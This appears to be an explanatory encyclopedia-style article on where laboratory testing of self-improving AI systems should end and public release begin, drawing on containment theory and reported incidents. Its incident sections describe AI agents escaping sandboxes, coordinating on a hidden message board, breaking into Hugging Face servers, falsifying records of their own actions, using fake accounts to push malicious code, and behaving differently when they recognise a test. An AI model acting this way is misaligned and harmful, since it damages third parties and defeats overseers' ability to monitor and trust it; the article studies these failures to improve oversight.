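# Laboratory testing and public release of self-generating learning systems: where acceptable testing ends

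## The dispute and the systems it concerns

A self-generating learning system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that creates or changes the rules by which it or its successor learns. Researchers have built small ones that write new learning rules for simulated robots and card games, and the largest AI companies now use their models to do much of the work of building the next ones. A developer can test such a system in a contained setting, where its mistakes do not affect the public, or release it to the public and observe the results. People disagree about whether a developer may release such a system before anyone has shown that it is safe.

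The disagreement began over simpler systems. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the technology investor Roger McNamee asked in a TIME essay, *There Is Only One Question That Matters with AI*, whether private companies should be free to "run uncontrolled experiments" on the whole population, and whether the law should let them release a product before showing that it is safe. By "uncontrolled" McNamee meant without guardrails or safety nets, not without a comparison group, as a statistician would. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made the same comparison in a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026. "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment," Bengio said, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Bengio contrasted AI with aviation, construction and medicines, where makers must first satisfy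 independent evaluators. Six weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio had given some of the reasons for this concern: AI agents at leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks, and the companies had no convincing technical remedy. These containment failures are also a problem for anyone who wants testing kept in the laboratory.

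Those who favour release reply that a laboratory cannot reproduce public use, because its testers are few and rarely behave like fraudsters or people in distress. By McNamee's figures, ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, far more than any test panel. Its developer, OpenAI, calls its policy of releasing successive systems publicly to learn from their use "iterative deployment". Some defenders add that delay has drawbacks too, because useful products arrive late and rivals do not wait. McNamee reported a version of this argument in which the rival is China, and rejected it. The number of users is also a problem for the defenders, because a flaw that appears only among 100 million people has already reached them by the time it appears.

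### Training, weights and release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. In the simplest case, the developer gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer, called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, such as moves in a game, and receives a numerical score for how well things turned out, since there is no right answer to compare with. This score is called the reward.

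A learning rule, or update rule, converts that experience into changes in the weights. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, write its core, slightly simplified here, as

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, L(\theta_t; D_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $D_t$ for the experience gathered so far, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Ordinary training changes $\theta$ and leaves the rest of the line alone. A self-generating learning system changes $L$, or the code around it, and so changes what every later step of training will do.

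Most people use a trained model through an app. Programmers can build it into their own products through a programming interface, sending it text and getting text back while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. With an app or an interface, the developer can watch for problems and restore the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. Once other people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall those copies.

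### Frozen models and models that learn online

Most chatbots in use today are frozen models. Their weights stop changing before release, and conversations with users do not alter them. A frozen model can still surprise its developer, because people ask it new questions and connect it to new tools, but the weights in use are the same ones that were tested.

Online learning removes that assurance, because the developer keeps updating the model from live data while people use it. The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn its way of talking from users. Within hours users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Learning was only part of the trouble, because some of the worst posts were phrases that users had simply asked Tay to repeat. Microsoft had run user studies and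 stress tests beforehand, but these had not prepared Tay for a coordinated effort to make it misbehave. Both sides of the dispute can cite the case, because the release revealed a weakness that the tests had missed but also exposed the public to the resulting harm.

### Systems that search for new learning rules

Tay learned from changing data by a fixed method, but other systems change the method itself. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose loop is simple enough to follow in full. It starts from working code for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, split into five parts that cover, among other things, how the program processes observations, computes its losses and shapes the reward. Each round then runs as follows.

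1. A large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, proposes rewrites of one part. The search picks the part $k$ with the highest value of $\bar{r}_k + c_t\sqrt{\ln t / n_k}$, where $\bar{r}_k$ is the average gain from earlier rewrites of that part, $n_k$ is how often the search has tried it, $t$ is the number of tries overall and $c_t$ is a factor that shrinks over time. A part gets attention if it has paid off or if the search has neglected it. In a later phase the language model may rewrite several parts together, with short notes on earlier successes and failures added to its instructions.
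2. The system trains a fresh agent with the new rule in a simulator, where the agent might be a walking robot, a robot arm or a car.
3. It scores the rule by the agent's return, meaning the total reward that the agent collects after training.
4. It keeps or discards the rule, in stages. Every candidate gets a cheap trial of 50,000 simulated steps with one random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a run. The best of each round, and any others that beat the current leader's score at that stage, go on to 200,000 steps with two seeds while the budget lasts. Five finalists get a million steps with three seeds, and the highest score wins.

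The group estimates that fully training all 230 candidates in a search would take about 1,330 hours of GPU time, compared with about 87 hours with staging.

The winning rules beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN, the three algorithms tried. Those starting points were the group's own standard implementations. On nine walking and running tasks, the group restarted the SAC search from stronger open-source code and still found an improvement every time, but the median gain on those tasks fell from 20.1% to 2.6%.

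Chance also affects the results. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, the winning rule scored 2,887 with one random seed and 2.9 and 3.9 with the other two, so the reported average of about 965 is not close to any of the three scores. Li, Ge and colleagues also choose among the finalists by the same score they then report, which will tend to overstate the winner's performance.

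A discovered rule can also fit its test too closely. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaEvolve to rewrite algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. The search scored candidates on four games, and the researchers then tried the results on fourteen others. They measured exploitability, the amount that players could gain by switching to the best possible reply, so lower is better. One discovered algorithm had the lowest exploitability of the methods compared on 15 of the 18 games, but many of its components helped mainly on the four games used in the search. Removing a component that tracked volatility made exploitability about seven times worse on those games and only about 7% worse on the unseen ones. A version stripped to three core ideas did worse than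 the original on the search games but was roughly a quarter less exploitable on the unseen games.

In these experiments, the whole loop ran in simulators. The language model wrote learning rules for other, much smaller agents, while its own weights stayed frozen. No member of the public took part, though YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have tested the output of rule-writing systems on their users.

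### Agents that help build the next model

At the large AI companies, the loop is looser and involves many people. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. They write software, run experiments and look for faults in the training of their own successors. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement when each improved system makes the next improvement. Companies disagree on how much autonomy the term requires. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explained that some count any contribution from an AI to a better model, while others reserve the term for a process without people. In the same article, John Thickstun of Cornell University pointed out that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the broader definition.

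Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most quoted figures. In June 2026 its staff members Marina Favaro and Jack Clark said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. ABC News noted that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking that share, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes, and said that the company would bring in outside evaluators to check.

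OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure, comparing the amount of work done by agents and people. It reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still do part of the work, however. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, according to the same publication, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also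 still set the priorities and decide what to scale or deploy.

These numbers, such as lines of code and hours of running time, measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI expects research as a whole to advance more slowly than these numbers grow, because work that is hard to automate becomes the bottleneck. (Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power than the year before.) OpenAI does believe that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. Self-acceleration is a stronger claim, that each generation shortens the time to the next by more than the last one did. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published studies and found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no demonstration of reliably accelerating improvement.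 According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic similarly held in the summer that nobody had achieved the full loop, but that it could arrive before most institutions were ready.

Outsiders have had trouble checking how much AI research and development at Anthropic has sped up, and the public record leaves the question open. The evaluation organisation METR examined it from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

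### How long a test result holds

A test of a frozen model stays relevant for as long as people use that model, though new tools or new kinds of user can make it less relevant. A model that learns online keeps changing its weights, so a test describes only the weights it had that day. Tests of the chatbot Tay were out of date less than a day after its release.

Small edits to a system's learning rule can produce qualitatively different learning, as Sygkounas and colleagues stress. They saw no way to judge a new rule except by training with it from start to finish, which they did 25 times for each candidate, on five tasks with five seeds apiece. A good result for one version of a rule is therefore weak evidence about the next, in live trials as well as in the laboratory. A month of public use shows the developer how that month's version behaved. Testing the new version does not always settle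 the matter either. The Tokyo company Sakana AI, which has built such systems for two years and opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026, lists among the failures it has met "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" and agents that find ways around their constraints.

When agents help build the next model, the developer usually releases each successor as a frozen model and can in principle test it from scratch. If agents shorten the interval between models, they also shorten the time available for this testing, unless the developer delays release.

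## What makes a laboratory a contained place to test

Society forgives scientists for mistakes in a laboratory that it would not forgive elsewhere. A chemist can learn from a failed reaction that might require a factory owner to compensate the neighbours. In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) traced this exemption to royal privileges that scientists gained during the seventeenth century, and argued that it holds only under two conditions.

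1. What researchers do in the laboratory must have practically no effect outside it. The design of the experiment has to make its operations reversible or interruptible, or keep their effects small enough to neglect.
2. What researchers claim must have practically no effect on everyday discourse outside science. If other scientists reject a claim, or accept it and later change their minds, it must be possible in principle to stop it circulating.

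Containment means the arrangements that meet the condition on operations by keeping a test's effects inside the test or making them reversible or negligible. It is a matter of degree. Krohn and Weyer call the isolated laboratory an ideal that real ones only approximate, because an action in a laboratory changes the world as irreversibly as any other. Containment therefore depends on keeping the damage small.

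Interruptibility is the weakest of their alternatives. Stopping an experiment does not undo its effects, so an off switch contains a process only if someone notices the trouble and acts before those effects grow large. In the AI cases of 2026, people often failed to notice the trouble in time.

### The wall, the off switch and the small dose

AI laboratories usually contain a model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions and limits the code it can run and the networks it can reach. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. For example, a model that writes software needs outside packages, and a developer may let it fetch them through an internal service. Containment then depends on that service and on every other system the sandbox can contact. Developers also have to guard the model's weights, since anyone who copied them could run the model without the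 sandbox.

The off switch is the developer's power to end a run, together with the monitoring people use to decide when to end it. Inside the sandbox, the developer can also reverse a run's effects by deleting the virtual computer and starting a new one, but it can't do this to another company's server.

Toxicologists limit the harm of a test by giving a small dose. An AI developer can similarly limit the number of agents, their running time and computing power, and the tools and passwords they receive. RLDiscover's low-compute first trials of each new learning rule were a small dose in this sense, though the aim was to save computing time, and its agents had nothing outside the simulator to act on. For agents that can act outside a simulator, what they can reach matters more than how long they run, because a single action, such as publishing a password, can do more harm than thousands of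 others.

The condition on claims applies to test results because a developer that finds a model safe may release it on the strength of that finding. If the finding is wrong, the developer can correct its publications and withdraw an app, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. With a self-generating learning system, an error can also reach the public through a later model, because whatever the system's training runs reward may shape its successor.

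### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran such tests to learn what its models could do and to decide which safeguards they would need on release. A model that refuses to attack anything cannot show the limits of its skill, so OpenAI left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products, and only the sandbox was left to contain the agents. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had "intentionally not enabled" the classifiers.

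OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. The agents found weaknesses in an internal service that their sandboxes shared, left messages for one another there, and eventually got onto the internet. Many of them had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

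Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company investigating. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always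 on a small scale.

The transcripts were so long and numerous that the three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked.

Outside OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI added in an update on 28 July that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild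 its servers, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of data that was once public.

OpenAI also had an off switch and several occasions to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the 27 June alert. The other entries in this table come from OpenAI's August account.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
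| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the shared service | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

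The agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before OpenAI began to stop them. By then, Hugging Face's security team had found and halted the activity on its side. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones behind the incident were using exceptionally large amounts of computation to reason about their tasks. By Krohn and Weyer's standard, the test was not contained, because OpenAI could interrupt it but did not do so in time.

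After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. It also announced stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded instead that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. The new measures did not end the problem, and in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino's (2026) Fortune report, *'We can't trust them completely'*.

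OpenAI's review also found that, during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the July test. If so, an error in a training process that looked contained carried over into the test through the model's weights.

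### Tests that reached real people by mistake or by design

The OpenAI agents broke through the barrier meant to contain them, but in four cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models, a configuration error had left Claude connected to the real internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts.

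Anthropic's search for these cases shows how hard it can be to notice a failure of containment. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic filter sent 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. Nobody could have interrupted the January test in time, because Anthropic didn't know about the failure for about seven months.

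The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, deliberately gave agents internet access during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, whose models also took part in such tests, the aim was to let agents find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It no longer gives agents internet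 access by default in these tests.

That conclusion seems right. A safety test is meant to find out whether a model behaves well, so it cannot rely on good behaviour to stay safe. Still, AISI had a reason to allow internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. Developers can build imitations of the internet, but these take effort and leave things out.

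Monitoring has sometimes worked. AISI has described another cybersecurity test that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

### Whether internal deployment counts as a laboratory

All of these incidents happened during tests, with a task and a score. But much of what happens inside an AI company is ordinary work. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model for the company's own purposes, before or instead of releasing it. People often treat internal deployment as part of the laboratory because the public cannot use the model.

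At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, which Gioino reported on 2 October, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, questioned how safe this stage is. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not applied their internal safeguards. Chan called running models with cyber safeguards off "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, and doubted that the safety tests companies publish before a release reflect how the companies have used the model.

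Chan did not tie the warning to a particular case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that they ran models without the public versions' safeguards during the incidents. Both confirmations concern tests, where a developer has a reason to turn safeguards off. They are weaker evidence about everyday internal work, where a developer has much less reason to do so and the public knows little about which safeguards apply.

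Even with good safeguards, internal deployment fits Krohn and Weyer's condition poorly. A developer can throw away the sandbox when a test ends, but internal work is meant to last. Claude, for instance, writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. If a developer discovered that a model had been making a subtle error for six months, it would have to find and undo that error in everything built on the model's work, perhaps including the next model. It could stop using the model at once, but that would slow its research. OpenAI accepted some slowdown in July, when it tightened controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

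A developer does have far more control over internal use than over a public release. The users are its own employees, it can record everything they do with the model, and no outsider holds a copy. OpenAI could therefore lock away the model behind the Hugging Face attack within weeks. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer describe a similar intermediate case in nuclear power. The high-temperature reactor at Hamm-Uentrop in Germany was a working plant, but its builders also designed it to investigate a new approach to reactor safety, and Krohn and Weyer agree with those who called it a research installation.

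OpenAI had built the model behind the July incident purely for research and never meant to release it. A rule requiring proof of safety before public release would not have applied to this model, and deciding never to release a model does not by itself contain it.

### Effects that appear only at full scale

Even a perfectly contained test may fail to answer the question people most want answered. Laboratory scientists study simplified objects in conditions they can hold steady. Krohn and Weyer point out that if the power fails during an experiment, the scientist keeps the theory and blames the power supply, whereas the designer of a working plant has to include power failures in the theory. They conclude that putting a technology to use always produces knowledge nobody could have obtained otherwise.

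Their main example is dioxin, a poisonous by-product of making certain weedkillers and wood preservatives. In 1949, workers at a Monsanto plant in West Virginia and at the German company Boehringer's plant in Hamburg developed a severe skin disease. A Hamburg scientist working with Boehringer identified dioxin as the cause and found that even a 0.001% solution was harmful when brushed on a rabbit's ear. Boehringer changed its process to produce much less dioxin, and in 1957 it told manufacturers around the world about the danger and the remedy. Many kept using the old process as demand grew. Reports of psychological disorders among workers followed in 1961, and of skin disease among customers in 1962. During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed Agent Orange, which contained one of these weedkillers, for about a decade. Data collected during the war indicated that the chemicals damaged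 the environment and caused birth defects.

Krohn and Weyer argue that no laboratory could have found all this in advance. The long-term effects arise when a substance interacts with a complex environment. Researchers don't know beforehand which effects to look for or how long to wait, and they would need far more people than a laboratory can study. The effects can therefore be seen only once people use the substance. Dow, one of the manufacturers, was accused of doing no research on long-term exposure, and Krohn and Weyer replied that the exposure itself was that research.

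Dioxin supports their argument only in part. The rabbit test revealed an extreme poison, and by 1957 manufacturers had both a warning and a safer process, but Dow filed the letter and forgot it. The full range of harms became known only through large-scale use, but much of the harm came after laboratory evidence had given manufacturers good reason to change course. Someone who wants AI companies to prove safety first could cite the same history, because Dow failed to act on laboratory evidence it already had.

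Another of their cases shows how field experience and laboratory work can build on each other. In 1975, a candle that workers were using to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The main American reactor safety study, from the year before, had not considered that a fire in cable insulation could start a major accident. Once engineers knew of the danger, they simulated it and found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. They could have run those simulations earlier, but nobody had thought to. Similarly, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitoring software better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour.

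Some knowledge depends on the people and places where a technology is used. Matthias Gross, an environmental sociologist writing in Chemistry World, argues that general principles from the laboratory cannot supply it, and that researchers have to leave the laboratory to learn how a particular community will respond. How users would coordinate to abuse Microsoft's chatbot Tay was knowledge of this kind. Gross does not think this justifies lower safety standards. Researchers should first show that they have no other responsible way to learn what they need, and they must still contain the hazards.

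Developers can, however, study some effects of scale inside a laboratory without public use, at least those that depend only on agents interacting with one another. The message board at OpenAI emerged among large numbers of agents running side by side, with no members of the public involved. A test of one agent at a time would have missed it. But studying these effects requires running more agents together, and the July test shows how much stronger the containment then needs to be.

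### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a laboratory test than after release, because it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Tests of a chemical such as dioxin do not have this problem, because it is as poisonous in a laboratory as in a field.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

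A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $p$ the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and $q$ the rate in the others. The laboratory observes

$$r = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

while the public will mostly meet something closer to $q$, if the model takes real use to be real. With $a = 0.96$, the observed rate $r$ is almost entirely $p$. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If all of them count, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If only the 40 unsuspecting runs count, the limit rises to about 7%.

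This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or believe it is being tested and behave as it would anyway. The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

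Developers need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, but there is little evidence on this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single, rather artificial environment.

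Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little or nothing on whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The same uncertainty affects the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in researchers' tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains this.

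Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the AISI incident, in which the people attacked were real. In the simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Its stated belief that nothing was real may therefore have been as much an excuse as a mistake.

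Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises deserves less weight, because a model capable of deception could look harmless under evaluation and act differently after release. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, has warned of this risk and wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then detect awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words, and alter the internal signals associated with it to see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo expects that, without such access, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims that a model will stay under control.

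## What makes a live test a controlled experiment

A developer whose model recognises laboratory tests has a reason to try it on real users. Critics often call such trials uncontrolled experiments, but "controlled" has two meanings. To a statistician, a controlled experiment has a comparison group. Some people get the new version, others keep the old one, and the difference in their outcomes shows the new version's effect. In ordinary speech, a process is controlled if somebody can limit its effects and stop it, and McNamee found this second kind of control missing.

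Traditional scientific experiments have both kinds of control. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, describes an experimenter who chooses the system to study, sets the conditions, including the make-up of any control group, and decides when to start and stop. (The experimenter does not control the outcome, or there would be no point in running the experiment.)

A test outside the laboratory can provide a controlled comparison without containing the harm it causes, or the reverse. Suppose a developer gives a random half of its users an assistant that sends emails on their behalf. By comparing the two halves, the developer can estimate how many extra mistaken emails the assistant causes, but it cannot unsend them. In contrast, the early flights of the American space shuttle had some protection for the crews, in the form of ejector seats, but nothing to compare the flights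 with. According to Krohn and Weyer, the shuttle flew several times before anyone had confirmed its reliability for manned flight, to save money on expensive tests. The successful flights were then used to justify lower reliability standards, and the seats were later removed.

A controlled experiment in the full sense is a planned test with a stated hypothesis, a comparison, measured outcomes and a rule for stopping. The stopping rule protects participants if the test goes badly and prevents the developer from ending it when the results happen to look good.

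### When a release counts as research

Krohn and Weyer set three requirements for experimental research. Someone must form hypotheses about what will happen. Someone must also arrange a situation that can test them, which means knowing the relevant conditions, deliberately varying some of them and preparing to observe the effects. Finally, the research process must be organised and linked to scientific institutions. Different people with different aims can meet these requirements, so a company that only wants to sell a product may still be carrying out part of an experiment. Without an organised research process, Krohn and Weyer prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes".

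Under these requirements, a company that releases a chatbot with no particular question in mind has not run an experiment, even if journalists later collect stories of harm and the public learns something from them. Gross and Krohn (2005), in *Society as experiment*, recall that some nineteenth-century writers called floods and acts of government experiments, and warn that in this sense almost anything counts. Meeting the three requirements does not give anyone the power to stop a test or undo its effects, which Krohn and Weyer treat separately as conditions of containment.

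Viola Schiaffonati's *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (2015) offers a partial answer to developers who might object that they cannot form hypotheses about behaviour nobody has foreseen. It distinguishes control *a priori*, where the experimenter fixes the important factors before the test, from control *a posteriori*, where part of this work happens after the technology has entered its real surroundings. Her example is an autonomous robot. Its designers may have programmed it to avoid obstacles with straight sides, but they can hardly predict what it will do when it meets a round one, or when its wheels slip on an unfamiliar floor. They can still choose a question, run the robot in a real building, measure what it does, explain the failures and improve the design.

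This is a fair description of how AI companies learn from successive releases. But most of the control that Schiaffonati places after release, such as measuring performance and explaining the data, applies to what the researchers conclude and does little to limit what happens to the people nearby. The search-and-rescue robots in the same article have trained operators who can step in, while someone talking to a chatbot at home usually has no one to do so. Kroes adds that if the developer redesigns a technology during the test, the thing under test has changed, and it is no longer clear what was learned or about which version. This kind of exploration is therefore good at finding problems that nobody had listed, like the coordinated abuse of Tay, but poor at estimating how common they are.

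### Six kinds of live test

The usual kinds of live test differ in whether they include a comparison and whether the developer can monitor the effects, stop the test, and reverse what happened. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) includes monitoring, stopping, and reversal among its conditions for introducing a technology whose risks are still unknown. *Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015), which discusses burying nuclear waste, distinguishes whether a responsible body could switch to an alternative from whether anyone could undo the consequences. A rollback makes the switch but does not undo the consequences.

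The first five rows of this table assume that the developer runs the system on its own computers.

| Live test | Compare | Watch | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Yes, between random groups | Yes, for the outcomes it measures | Yes | The version, but only some effects |
| Small pilot | Usually not | Yes, closely | Yes | The version, and few people have effects to undo |
| Public "beta" | Usually not, since users volunteer | Partly, through logs and complaints | Yes | The version, but only some effects |
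| Gradual percentage rollout | Yes, if chance decides who goes first | Yes | Yes, before most users have it | The version, but only some effects |
| Release to everyone at once | Only with the period before | Yes | Yes, after everyone has had it | The version, but only some effects |
| Downloadable weights | Not by the developer | Hardly | No | No |

An A/B test offers the best comparison because the developer randomly assigns each user one of two versions. It can still miss any outcome that the developer does not measure.

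A pilot has a different purpose from a controlled experiment. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe it as a small first trial to find out whether a system is workable, whether people accept it and what goes wrong in practice. Its size and close supervision limit the damage from an unexpected failure. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to limit their claims to feasibility, acceptance and practical problems, since a pilot's data are usually unfit for judging how well the system works.

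"Beta" means that a product is unfinished, and we can infer little from it about how the test is designed. Volunteers for a beta are probably more skilled and more forgiving than later users. If there is a waiting list, the developer could make a proper comparison by drawing lots for early access and following both groups.

In a gradual percentage rollout, the developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 20%. If the developer picks these users at random, this is an A/B test with unequal groups. But the developer has to compare users on the same days, because if the share jumps from 1% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, weekend users will be heavily over-represented among those with the new version. The steps limit harm only if somebody checks the results and is willing to stop the rollout.

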